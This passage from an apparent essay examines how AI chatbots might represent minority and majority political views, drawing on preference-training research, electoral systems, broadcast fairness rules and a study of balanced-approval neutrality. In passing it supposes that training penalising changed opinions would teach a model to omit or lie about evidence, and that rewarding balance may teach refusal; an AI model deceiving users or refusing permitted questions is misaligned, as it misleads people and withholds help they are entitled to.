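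The model doesn't always collapse towards the majority. Suppose the reference model recommends abolition 90 percent of the time, while 60 percent of judges prefer keeping the tax. With β at 1, the odds of abolition after training are 9 × 40/60, or 6 to 1, so the model still recommends it 86 percent of the time. Lopsided reference models seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer in each pair, while the scores implied more even preferences. They suspect length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its word probabilities, which makes long answers much less likely than short ones.

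They also propose replacing the usual penalty with a reward for varied answers. In theory, the model then gives each answer as often as the scores imply. Their first version made OPT-1.3B, a small model, write near-gibberish, so they applied the new rule only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model. This reduced the mismatch between the model and the scores by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. The models are old, but the experiment shows that developers can reduce collapse by changing what they train for.

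### Whether the average user benefits

A defender of preference training might accept some unfairness to minorities if the training satisfied users on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied whether it does. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any permitted model could give users to the average satisfaction the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average satisfaction available.

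They suppose that a user's satisfaction with an answer runs from 0 to 1, and that a user prefers the better of two answers with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s × d)),

where d is the difference in satisfaction and s is how reliably choices follow it. If s is 5, a difference of 0.1 leads someone to choose the better answer 62 percent of the time, and a difference of 1 leads them to choose it 99 percent of the time. The second person has ten times as much at stake, but their choices are only about four times as far from an even split. Comparisons therefore understate strong preferences.

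As a result, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2 if each user makes a single comparison. For an s of 5, the limit is about 2.5. An alternative called Nash learning achieves this limit by looking for a model that no permitted rival would beat in head-to-head comparisons. For large values of s, ordinary preference training has a distortion at least about twice this limit, and the distortion can grow exponentially with s when the model also has to stay close to its reference model. These proofs cover worst cases, so real chatbots may do much better.

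Nash learning does not protect minorities, however. If one answer beats all the others and training doesn't keep the model close to its reference model, the model gives that answer every time. In the example with four views, Nash learning would always recommend abolishing the tax, whereas ordinary preference training would favour the compromise of keeping it.

### Several views in one answer

All of this assumes that each answer contains one view. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found that training often leads a model to include more than one. They put 434 short questions on controversial topics to the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2, and collected five answers to each question from each version. GPT-4 then classified each answer as yes, no, both or other. The pretrained model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model presented both sides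 far more often, and its five answers to a question were more alike. Its answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37.

On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues looked for content in the pretrained model's answers that was missing from the chat model's. Most of it was unhelpful. They conclude that the apparent loss of diversity comes largely from dropping poor answers and combining several good ones into a longer answer. On this account, the model shifts from distributional pluralism to Overton pluralism.

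This is compatible with preference collapse, because the winning answer may be a balanced one. Sorensen and colleagues had suggested that preference training could have this effect if users like such answers. Suppose the judges in the tax example can also choose a balanced answer that sets out all four views, and everyone ranks it just below the case for their own view. The balanced answer gets 46 percent against A, 70 against B, 90 against C and 94 against D, for an average of 75. B's average falls to 65 and A's stays at 54, so the balanced answer wins.

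The finding has limits. Lake and colleagues tested a small model from 2023, and an answer that presents both sides of a yes-or-no question may still leave out less common positions. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, eight models averaged only 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1 on a measure of how many views they cover. Presenting both sides can also be false balance, as it would be for one of the 434 questions, which is about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A one-word answer has no room for a second view, so when users ask for one, a model that has collapsed will give nearly all of them the same word.

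### Telling a minority that it is wrong

A majoritarian chatbot tells people who want to keep the inheritance tax that the government should abolish it, solely because more people disagree with them than agree. People who lose a vote have to obey the law but don't have to believe it is a good one, whereas a recommendation is a claim about what is right. The number of people who share that view counts as evidence only if something like Condorcet's assumptions holds, and nobody can show that it does on questions of value. The same people may also lose repeatedly. Members of a small religious group could find that the chatbot's answers contradict their views on abortion, assisted dying and most other questions they care about.

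A defender can reply that if an answer can give only one view, the majority's disappoints the fewest people. More users get their own view this way than if the chatbot samples its answers or gives a less popular view that its developer favours.

Answering with the majority makes sense when a chatbot must choose a side, but it seldom has to. If a user wants a very short answer about whether something should be abolished, the chatbot can say "Most adults here would abolish it", which is true whether or not abolition is a good idea. An AI agent has less freedom. If a residents' association asks one to draft a petition for a new speed limit, and the members are split between 20 and 30 miles per hour, the agent may have to pick one. Following the majority is reasonable if the members all have about as much at stake. But if nearly all the accidents happen on one street, its residents have a good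 case for more than an equal say.

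## What elections show about proportional and majority rules

Countries have been choosing between majority and proportional rules for much longer than AI developers have, and their experience is useful to developers. But an election settles both who will speak in parliament and, less directly, what the government will do. A chatbot's answer resembles the first much more than the second.

### Mill's case for representing everyone

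In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill complained that people confuse government by the whole people with government by the majority alone. He accepted that a minority must be outvoted in parliament, but not that it should have no members there. "Is it necessary that the minority should not even be heard?" he asked. On this view, a party supported by 40 percent of voters should have 40 percent of the seats, so that its members can make their case before they are outvoted.

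Leaving minorities unrepresented can also put a minority in charge. If the winner in every constituency gets 51 percent of the vote, and 51 percent of the members pass a law, the voters who elected those members make up 0.51 × 0.51, or 26 percent, of the total. Mill called this rule by "a majority of the majority".

Defenders of the existing system replied that a party that loses in one place wins in another, so the results balance overall. Mill thought this was roughly true in his day but would stop being true if every adult could vote, because manual workers would then be the majority everywhere.

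His remedy was a scheme by the lawyer Thomas Hare. Officials divide the number of voters by the number of seats to get a quota, which in Britain today would be about 44,000 votes. Any candidate who gets that many votes, from anywhere in the country, wins a seat. Voters rank the candidates, and if a voter's favourite has no chance or already has enough votes, the vote passes to the next candidate.

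Mill expected proportional representation to improve debate as well as fairness. Majority members would have to answer the minority's arguments, and would sometimes discover that their own views were wrong. The country would also learn whether the winning opinion would still win if votes were "weighed as well as counted". Mill was thinking mainly of a highly educated minority, but the argument applies to any minority with a good case.

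### Bagehot's reply

The journalist Walter Bagehot was in Mill's minority, having been a Liberal voter for twenty years in a county that always elected two Tories. He still rejected Hare's scheme in *The English Constitution* (1867).

He argued that if voters could form their own constituencies, politics would become a contest to form them. An ordinary Liberal couldn't find a thousand like-minded people by writing letters, so party managers would do it and pick obedient candidates. Chapels and other groups with strong beliefs would organise themselves, filling parliament with members for every "ism". Those members would have to repeat their supporters' doctrine or lose their seats. A member for a geographical constituency is free to think because the voters there have no agreed doctrine.

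Parliament chooses the government, so Bagehot believed that most members had to be moderate, or they would choose immoderate ministers and pass violent laws. Part of his prediction is hard to test, since British parties later became highly disciplined without proportional representation.

### Being heard and deciding

In Mansbridge's terms, a chatbot's answer is part of deliberation rather than aggregation. Bagehot's main objection therefore doesn't apply, because including extreme views in an answer doesn't put extreme ministers in office.

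Mill's best argument for exact proportions doesn't apply to an AI's answers. He warned that a majority of representatives, each elected by a bare majority, could rule with the support of only about 26 percent of voters. That danger arises only when people vote. His argument for hearing minorities doesn't depend on exact numbers, since he thought even a few able members would influence a whole assembly.

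Bagehot's worry about doctrinaire members applies to AI answers too. If a developer collects the case for each view from its keenest supporters, the answer may read like a set of rival manifestos. People who would accept a compromise, or who haven't decided, will find nothing in it like their own thinking.

When an AI agent drafts a petition for a divided residents' association, it is deciding something, so the majority has a stronger claim. Mill would still want the agent to hear the minority's arguments first.

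### The Gallagher index

The most widely used measure of how far an election departs from proportionality is the Gallagher index, which the political scientist Michael Gallagher devised in the late 1980s. Wikipedia's *Gallagher index* describes it as the square root of half the sum of the squared differences between votes and seats:

G = √(½ Σ (v_i − s_i)²),

where v_i is party i's percentage of the votes and s_i its percentage of the seats. A perfectly proportional result scores 0, and the maximum is 100.

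Suppose three parties win 50, 30 and 20 percent of the votes, and 60, 30 and 10 percent of the seats. Subtracting each party's seat share from its vote share gives −10, 0 and 10. The squares of these differences add up to 200, half of that is 100, and the square root of 100 is 10.

The older Loosemore–Hanby index, which is total variation distance expressed as a percentage, adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. It also gives 10 here. The two indices give different values when there are many small errors. If five parties each get 2 points too many seats and five get 2 points too few, Loosemore–Hanby still gives 10 but Gallagher gives only 4.5. According to *Least squares index*, a Trinity College Dublin page on Gallagher's measure, different measures can rank the same results differently. A developer who wants to score answers this way has to decide whether one large distortion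 is worse than many small ones.

The index can score answers based on the invented inheritance survey, in which the four views have 54, 30, 10 and 6 percent support. An answer that gives all its space to abolition, the majority view, scores 39.7. An answer that gives each view a quarter of the space scores 26.9, which is more disproportional than any British general election. This score shows how far the neutral standard is from the proportional one, but it is a poor reason to reject the neutral standard, which doesn't aim at proportionality.

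### Britain in 2024

Britain elects one member per constituency, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The Electoral Reform Society's *A System Out of Step* (2024) sets out what happened in July 2024, when five parties each won more than 5 percent of the vote:

| Party | Share of votes | Seats (of 650) | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 33.7% | 411 | 63.2% |
| Conservatives | 23.7% | 121 | 18.6% |
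| Reform UK | 14.3% | 5 | 0.8% |
| Liberal Democrats | 12.2% | 72 | 11.1% |
| Greens | 6.7% | 4 | 0.6% |

The Gallagher index was 23.6, against a previous British record of 20.6 in 1983. The Society campaigns for proportional representation, but academics agree that the result set a record. Reform UK won more votes than the Liberal Democrats but a fourteenth as many seats, because its supporters were spread too evenly across the country to win in many places. Wins in some constituencies did not make up for losses in others, although Mill's opponents had said they would.

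In the 2024 UK general election, Labour doubled its seats while gaining only 1.6 points in the vote. *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* (Miori and Green, 2025) gives three explanations: tactical voting between Labour and the Liberal Democrats, competition from Reform UK for Conservative votes, and large swings to Labour in Scotland. Most of this doesn't apply to a chatbot, which has no constituencies. But competition between similar options can still distort its picture of opinion, because a survey that lists two versions of one proposal separately can split its supporters and make a less popular rival look like the leading view.

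Tactical voting also makes election results less reliable as an estimate of opinion. About one voter in three told pollsters they were voting for a party other than their favourite. A developer who treated vote shares as the distribution of opinion would therefore be copying people's guesses about who could win as well as their preferences.

### A threshold missed by 9,529 votes

Germany allocates parliamentary seats in proportion to votes, but normally only among parties that win at least 5 percent of the national vote or three constituencies. In February 2025 a new party, the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), which combined left-wing economics with opposition to immigration, won 4.981 percent and no seats. *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt* (Rath, 2026) reports that it was 9,529 votes short. No party had ever missed the threshold by so little, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Keine Neuauszählung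 der Bundestagswahl* (2026). The BSW blamed counting errors and demanded a recount, but in November 2026 the Constitutional Court announced that it had rejected the complaint as speculation.

Those votes affected who could govern. According to the official results in the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025), the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats together won about 45 percent of the vote and 328 of the 630 seats, 12 more than they needed for a majority. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the BSW believes it should have 35 seats. If the other parties had lost those seats in proportion to their size, the coalition would have had about 310 seats and no majority.

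Parties that won no seats received 13.7 percent of all votes. Even so, the Gallagher index calculated from the official figures is only about 6.5, far below Britain's.

The usual defence of a threshold is that it makes governments easier to form. That doesn't apply to a chatbot, whose developer can only say that a threshold keeps answers short. A view with 4.98 percent support is as worth knowing about as one with 5 percent.

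A threshold may also reduce support for the views it excludes. The Staatszeitung reports that the BSW has received less attention since it failed to enter parliament, that its poll ratings have fallen, and that it missed the threshold in two of that autumn's three state elections. Other things may also have hurt the party, including an internal dispute over working with the far-right AfD. A chatbot that leaves out a view because few people hold it could plausibly have a similar effect, so that even fewer people hold the view by the next survey.

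German law exempts parties of national minorities from the 5 percent threshold, so the SSW, which represents Danes and Frisians in the north, has one seat with 0.2 percent of the vote. A developer could copy this exemption. A chatbot asked about funding for Danish-language schools should explain what the Danish minority wants, however small it is.

### How close governments are to the public

Political scientists have studied for decades whether proportional elections produce governments closer to public opinion than majority elections do. If they do, the proportional standard might have an advantage even where something has to be decided.

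In the best-known broad comparison, *Patterns of Democracy* (1999, revised in 2012), Arend Lijphart scored 36 democracies on ten features and distinguished majoritarian democracies from consensus democracies, which tend to have proportional elections and coalition governments. After adjusting for wealth and population, he found that consensus democracies managed their economies at least as well, elected more women and had less inequality. But the comparison can't show that proportional voting caused the better results, because the voting system is only one part of his score and countries like Denmark and Switzerland differ from the rest in many other ways.

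In a 1994 study of twelve democracies, John Huber and Bingham Powell found that governments in proportional systems were closer, on average, to the median citizen. Citizens had placed themselves on a left-right scale in surveys, and experts had placed the parties. Huber and Powell took a government's position to be the average of its parties' positions, weighted by their seats. If the median citizen is at 5, a coalition of a party at 4 with 30 seats and a party at 6 with 20 seats has a position of 4.8, so it is 0.2 away. A single-party government at 7 is 2 away.

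Later studies mostly failed to find the difference. In 2006 André Blais and Marc-André Bodet used newer international surveys in which voters placed the parties as well as themselves. Proportional systems had more parties far from the centre, but coalitions pulled governments back towards it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Powell replied in 2009 that the results had changed more because of the period studied than because of the method, which would mean that the earlier advantage was real but didn't last.

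Matt Golder and Jacek Stramski also found in 2010 that governments in proportional systems were not substantially closer to citizens. They then measured the gap between the distributions of opinion in the legislature and the electorate, much as the earth mover's distance does for a model's answers, and found it smaller in proportional systems.

Proportional elections fairly reliably produce parliaments that resemble the public, but it is doubtful that they produce governments closer to the centre of public opinion. This supports using proportional answers to show a chatbot's users what the public thinks. It gives little reason to expect that people who read those answers would make decisions closer to what the public wants. The studies also place everyone on a single left–right scale, whereas users ask about particular issues, and someone can be on the left on taxes and on the right on immigration.

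### Fragmentation and small-party leverage

Critics of proportional representation say that it splits parliaments into too many parties. Political scientists measure this with the effective number of parties,

N = 1 / Σ s_i²,

where s_i is now each party's share of the seats as a fraction. Three equal parties give an N of 3, while shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 2.2.

Trinity College Dublin's *Election indices* partly supports critics who say proportional rules fragment parliaments. Denmark's 2022 election was very proportional, with a Gallagher index of 1.13, and produced 7.2 effective parties. Canada's much less proportional 2021 election scored 13.39 and produced 2.8. Bulgaria, which also uses proportional representation, voted three times in 2021 and again in 2022 and 2023 because its parties repeatedly failed to form a lasting government. But proportional rules don't fragment a parliament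 when voters concentrate on a few parties, as in Austria's 1979 election, which had an index of 0.93 and only 2.2 effective parties.

A more serious charge is that small parties gain too much power. If three parties have 48, 46 and 6 percent of the seats, any two of them can form a majority, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the largest. In 1982 West Germany's Free Democrats, who had won about 11 percent of the vote, left their coalition with the Social Democrats and formed one with the Christian Democrats, replacing the chancellor without an election.

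This objection doesn't apply to a proportional answer. If 30 words of a 500-word answer are about taxing heirs, people who hold that view can't gain influence by threatening to leave, the way a small party in a coalition can. They would have that leverage only if every side could veto an answer it disliked.

Fragmentation is a problem for answers too, but for a different reason. Belgium's parliament had 9.7 effective parties after the 2019 election, and an answer that described ten positions would be tedious to read. But many Belgian parties are Dutch- and French-speaking counterparts with similar policies, so a developer can make the answer much shorter by grouping people by opinion instead of by vote.

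### Dividing airtime

Election broadcasting is a better model for a chatbot than parliament, because the law has to divide attention and not power.

In French presidential elections, the rule for dividing airtime changes as the vote approaches. At first, broadcasters give candidates time according to past results, opinion polls and how actively they campaign. During the official campaign, which begins about two weeks before the first round, all candidates get equal time. They must also get comparable slots, so a station can't confine minor candidates to the middle of the night. In 2022 the Trotskyist Nathalie Arthaud, who won 0.6 percent of the first-round vote, was entitled to as much time in those weeks as Emmanuel Macron, who won 28 percent.

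Equal time is workable in France because another rule limits the number of candidates. A candidate needs the signatures of 500 elected officials, and in 2022 only twelve people qualified. A chatbot that follows the neutral standard needs a similar way to limit the views it includes. France's move from proportional to equal time also suggests that different standards can suit different stages. Proportional time first shows voters who the main contenders are, and equal time then lets them compare the arguments just before they vote.

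In Britain, the regulator Ofcom requires broadcasters to give parties and independent candidates "due weight" during an election, judged by past electoral support, current support or both. Broadcasters must also consider covering candidates who have significant views but little support. A rule based only on the 2019 election would have given Reform UK about a seventh of the attention that its 2024 vote justified, because the party won 2 percent in 2019, as the Brexit Party, and about 14 percent in 2024. A developer who relies on an old survey can similarly give too little weight to an opinion that is spreading quickly.

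The United States required balance on issues as well as between candidates. From 1949, the fairness doctrine required licensed radio and television stations to cover controversial questions and present contrasting views, though it didn't require equal time for each view. The essay *AI's Political Architecture* explains that broadcast frequencies were scarce, so regulators didn't trust the market to let Americans hear all the relevant arguments. Critics said stations avoided controversy so they wouldn't have to give time to everyone with an opinion. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the doctrine in 1987, arguing in part that new technology had given Americans plenty of other sources. A separate rule on equal opportunities for candidates remains.

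The case for repeal is only partly convincing for chatbots, because competing models can converge on the same position, as they did in the Swiss study. The criticism about avoidance applies more directly, because a developer who penalises a model for one-sided answers but not for refusals may teach it to refuse.

Broadcasters also have an advantage over chatbots, because a station can interview one candidate on Monday and a rival on Thursday, and regular viewers will see both. A chatbot can't rely on balancing its answers across conversations, because many users will ask about the inheritance tax only once. Each answer has to be fair by itself, although a user can ask for more about a proposal that interests them, which a television viewer can't do.

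## Building a neutral answer

If every answer has to be fair by itself, neutrality is an obvious standard to consider. But people use "neutral" in at least six senses, and an answer can be neutral in one and biased in another.

### Six meanings of neutrality

| Meaning | What the chatbot does when a user asks about the inheritance tax | How it can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Declines to discuss the tax | It may refuse one side's requests more often |
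| Giving no opinion | Describes the debate without a recommendation | The wording can lean |
| Equal space | Gives each view the same number of words | One case may be feeble |
| Equal quality of argument | Argues each case equally well | Somebody has to judge the quality |
| Equal effect on users | Moves users no further towards one side than the other | It has to weaken good arguments |
| Equal approval | Gives an answer that each side approves of equally | A side can gain by withholding approval |

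Outright refusal now seems uncommon for ordinary political questions. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, none of the six models refused most neutrally worded requests on any of the 107 Swedish issues.

Withholding opinions is a weak test of neutrality, because a chatbot can favour a side without stating a view. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a speech that was well received but included controversial claims. A sentence about the speech leaves a worse impression if it ends with the controversy than if it ends with the good reception, though the facts are the same. They also asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a long list of harms it attributed to Christianity, but declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam" and blamed particular laws and extremist movements instead.

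Phan and colleagues measured equal quality by giving models matching requests about paired topics, such as socialism and capitalism. One score measured whether the rhetoric was the same for both topics, and another measured how helpful the answers were. Both scores are necessary because a model that hedges everything can score well on rhetoric without helping anyone, and a model that argues whatever it is asked to can be helpful but slanted each time. The best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47 percent for consistent rhetoric and 88 percent for helpfulness.

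They then trained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 prompts. On half of these, the reward was

r = r_balance × r_helpfulness,

so an even-handed answer that helped nobody earned nothing. The model's scores rose from 21 and 52 percent to 62 and 95 percent. However, a language model did the scoring, and *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

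In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes the intentions behind a government policy from its effects and from how it treats people with rival ways of life. Suppose legislators establish a church only because they expect it to strengthen the state's authority. Their intentions are neutral because they make no judgement about whether the church's teachings are true, but they still favour one religion. Patten therefore defends neutrality of treatment, under which policies accommodate rival ways of life equally. Similarly, a developer might cut the case for taxing heirs just to keep an AI's answers short. The developer has no political motive, but the answers still treat that view worse than the others.

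### Why a chatbot shouldn't aim to leave opinions unchanged

Equal effect may seem the most serious form of neutrality, because the main worry about political chatbots is their influence. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) cites an experiment from early 2024 in which people discussed politics with several models. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, but the conversations moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points.

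A developer could train this effect away by surveying users before and after their conversations and penalising the model whenever their views changed. Stray objects that the penalty would be the same whether a trick or a good argument changed a user's mind. Tax records that correct a false belief about who pays the inheritance tax would change some minds, so the model would learn to leave the records out, argue against them or lie about them. Training the model to move equal numbers of people in each direction has the same flaw. If the evidence favours one side, the model can even out its effect only by weakening that side's case or making the other side's misleadingly strong.

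Political philosophers long ago gave up on equal effects as a standard for neutrality. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls thought neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible" for a state, partly because schools inevitably shape the social climate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* say that defenders of state neutrality usually mention this version only to set it aside. A developer should still measure a chatbot's effect on opinion, because a large shift is a reason to look for manipulation, though not proof of it.

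### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no version of neutrality can fully succeed. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position. Doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain.

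They add technical reasons. Models learn from biased text and biased human judges. A model's answers also vary at random, so one that is neutral on average can give a particular user a slanted answer.

The argument from values is weaker than it seems because, as Patten points out, one can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. A country might stay out of a dispute between two neighbours to keep the friendship of a third. Likewise, developers can favour neutrality because they respect users' ability to make up their own minds, without claiming that this value is itself neutral. The other arguments show that a chatbot will always fall somewhat short of neutrality, but Fisher and colleagues accept that it can get closer. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it.

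| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | Not answering | Can withhold information people need, such as their rights |
| Output | Avoidance | Giving related facts without a direct answer | Frustrates users, and the choice of facts can imply a view |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Long answers, and disputes about what is reasonable |
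| Output | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and comparable topics alike | Rules out useful personalisation |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own bias | Can reinforce that bias |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the model's biases | Doesn't remove them |
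| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different biases | Users must compare them, and most models so far lean the same way |

These eight differ greatly in how neutral they are. Reflective neutrality is barely neutral, since the chatbot would tell one user that the inheritance tax is theft and the next that it is too low. The two kinds of transparency are worthwhile whatever standard a developer picks, but they disclose bias rather than reduce it. Reasonable pluralism is the most useful for a single answer to a contested question. It closely resembles Overton pluralism, so it too leaves open how to present each view.

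Fisher and colleagues also tested several models that are now old. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99 percent of its answers to questions about political opinions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 percent. The researchers thought questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights called for a plain answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints 69 percent of the time. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o did the labelling and a small check by two people found only 75 percent agreement.

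### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes letting the opposing sides judge how well an answer presents their views. He took the idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, where the test is whether the major participants in a dispute could all agree that an article presents their views accurately, even if they disagree with one another. Professional mediators have a similar ideal called multi-partiality, which means favouring everyone equally. For Stray, this approach is fair because the people who hold the views have equal dignity, whether or not their views are equally good.

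In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, he and four colleagues turned this into a formal rule. Suppose an issue has two sides, and let s₁ and s₂ be each side's approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other possible answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The rule chooses the answer on the frontier with the most balanced approval,

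y* = arg min f(s₁(y), s₂(y)), over all answers y on the frontier,

where f measures imbalance. The researchers mainly use the gap |s₁ − s₂|.

Suppose a developer has tested three answers:

| Answer | Approval from side 1 | Approval from side 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for side 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Makes both cases | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Says little of substance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

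The empty answer has the smallest gap, but it isn't on the frontier, because both sides approve more of the answer that makes both cases. The other two answers are on the frontier, because no answer in the table is better for both sides than either of them. The rule picks whichever of the two has the smaller gap, which is 0.02. Without the frontier, the rule would reward a chatbot for giving answers that both sides dislike equally.

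The theory assumes that each side has at least one answer it likes more than the other side does, and that the frontier is continuous, with no jumps. Moving along the frontier always raises one side's approval and lowers the other's, so under these assumptions the frontier crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one point. The researchers expect the frontier to be roughly continuous because a writer can reword an answer in endless small ways.

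At that point it makes no difference whether f is the gap between the two sides' approvals, their ratio or the lower of the two. The choice of f can matter when there are only a few answers to choose from. If one answer wins approvals of 0.50 and 0.55, and another wins 0.70 and 0.54, the first has the smaller gap. But the second has the higher minimum, and it raises one side's approval by 0.20 while lowering the other's by only 0.01. A developer with few candidate answers should therefore probably maximise the lower approval instead of minimising the gap.

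The researchers note in passing that one might prefer approval in proportion to each side's size. If side 1 had two-thirds of the population, the target would be two to one, and the rule would pick the answer with approval of 0.80 from side 1 and 0.40 from side 2. This is a strange kind of proportional standard, because if a side with 94 percent support approved at 0.80, the target for the remaining 6 percent would be about 0.05, and the rule would favor an answer that nearly everyone in the minority rejects. People in a small minority have as much reason as anyone else to want a fair account of their view.

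### The PARETO study

To test the rule, the researchers chose 20 US issues that depend on values, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. They collected eight answers of about 150 words per question, 1,600 in all. For each question, five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short introduction, one paragraph for each side, equal in length, and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs.

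Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted these ratings to scores from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). An average score of 0.50 therefore means that the average reaction was neutral, not that half the participants approved.

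| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where the rule picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

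Both sides liked the balanced answer, each only about 0.06 less than an answer that argued entirely for its own view. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. *AI's Political Architecture* similarly found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as better.

Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, GPT's by the widest margin. Grok's had almost no gap on average but reached the frontier on only one issue in 20, much like the empty answer in the example. Grok's gap also varied widely by issue, favoring liberals on abortion and affirmative action and conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Claude's default came close to the balanced answer, so a model may not need a rigid format to win approval from both sides.

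Balanced answers lost much more approval on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one on their own side, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 percent lower. The balanced answers gave both sides equal space, so the researchers attribute these losses to people who objected to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Agreement that the answer was fair fell by at most 2 percent on average, which suggests that people can recognise a fair answer even when they don't much like it. Every kind of answer did worse when the user's question was charged, especially default answers.

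The study shows that balanced answers can win fairly broad approval, but not that they are the best possible answers. The researchers say that average approval on each side rarely exceeded 0.70 and that they tested only eight answers to each question. Only about 19 people rated each answer, so the results compare kinds of answers rather than individual texts. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only US politics, chose the issues by hand, assumed each issue had two sides, and left factual disputes for later work. The participants came from an online panel that was younger and more female than the US population. They rated answers to other people's questions, and people asking their own might be less patient with the opposing case.

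A subtler problem is that the wording changed. In 2025 Stray wanted to ask people whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, but the main results come from asking whether they approve of the answer. Replies to the different statements were strongly correlated, and the main pattern held for all of them. But the results for fairness suggest that Stray's wording would penalise balance less on the hardest issues.

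### Who counts as a side

Like other versions of the neutral standard, the rule depends on how someone defines the sides. For gun control, the researchers found three common survey questions and based their definition on the one that contrasts gun control with gun rights. Someone who wants both strict background checks and a strong right to own guns doesn't clearly fit either side. Dividing people into liberals and conservatives, as Americans usually do, wouldn't have solved this, because most participants took a mixture of liberal and conservative positions across the study's four issues.

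A developer could instead find the sides from data by clustering people with similar opinions. One such method gives large enough groups the same guarantee as the method for choosing statements, so the developer would again need 17 sides to be sure of including the 6 percent who want to tax heirs. Stray thinks three to five sides may be the practical limit.

Positions that few people hold can therefore disappear from the answer. Suppose the two sides are abolishing the inheritance tax and having one in some form, and people who want to tax heirs make up 6 of the 46 percent on the second side. If an answer ignores their proposal and they all rate it 0, while the rest of their side rates it 0.75, the side's average is still 0.65. The rule can take more than two sides, but then a group of 6 percent has as much influence over the answer as one of 54 percent. A simpler remedy is to choose the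 main sides by approval and require every answer to mention less common proposals briefly. Stray also allows a position to count because it matters a lot to many people, even if few hold it, which would help groups whose interests are at stake.

### Gaining by disapproving

People who know how the rule works can exploit it. Suppose the example had a fourth answer that leans towards side 2, with approval of 0.50 from side 1 and 0.72 from side 2. If everyone rates honestly, the answer that makes both cases still wins. But if everyone on side 2 lowers all their ratings by 0.20, that answer appears to have 0.65 and 0.43, while the leaning one has 0.50 and 0.52, so the rule picks the leaning one. Side 2 gains by pretending to be harder to please. A side that sincerely distrusts AI and rates everything lower would get the same advantage.

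Ordinary preference training is vulnerable too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single dishonest judge can do almost unlimited damage to existing training methods. One person has less influence over an average of many people's bounded ratings, so the main risk to maximum equal approval is an organised campaign. Choosing raters at random and not telling them which model wrote the answer makes such a campaign harder.

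A developer can also compare how much lower each side rates a balanced answer than one written entirely for that side, a difference the PARETO study measured. Lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change this difference. People could still cheat by marking down only the balanced answers, but they would have to recognise them. A few people who call every mention of the other side unacceptable shouldn't be able to dictate the result.

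### The status quo and the better argument

Critics say neutrality protects the status quo. *AI's Political Architecture* warns that neutrality can suppress new ideas, and feminist legal scholars such as Catharine MacKinnon have argued that treating unequal groups alike keeps them unequal. If a chatbot takes no side on the inheritance tax, the current law stays in force and continues to benefit the same people.

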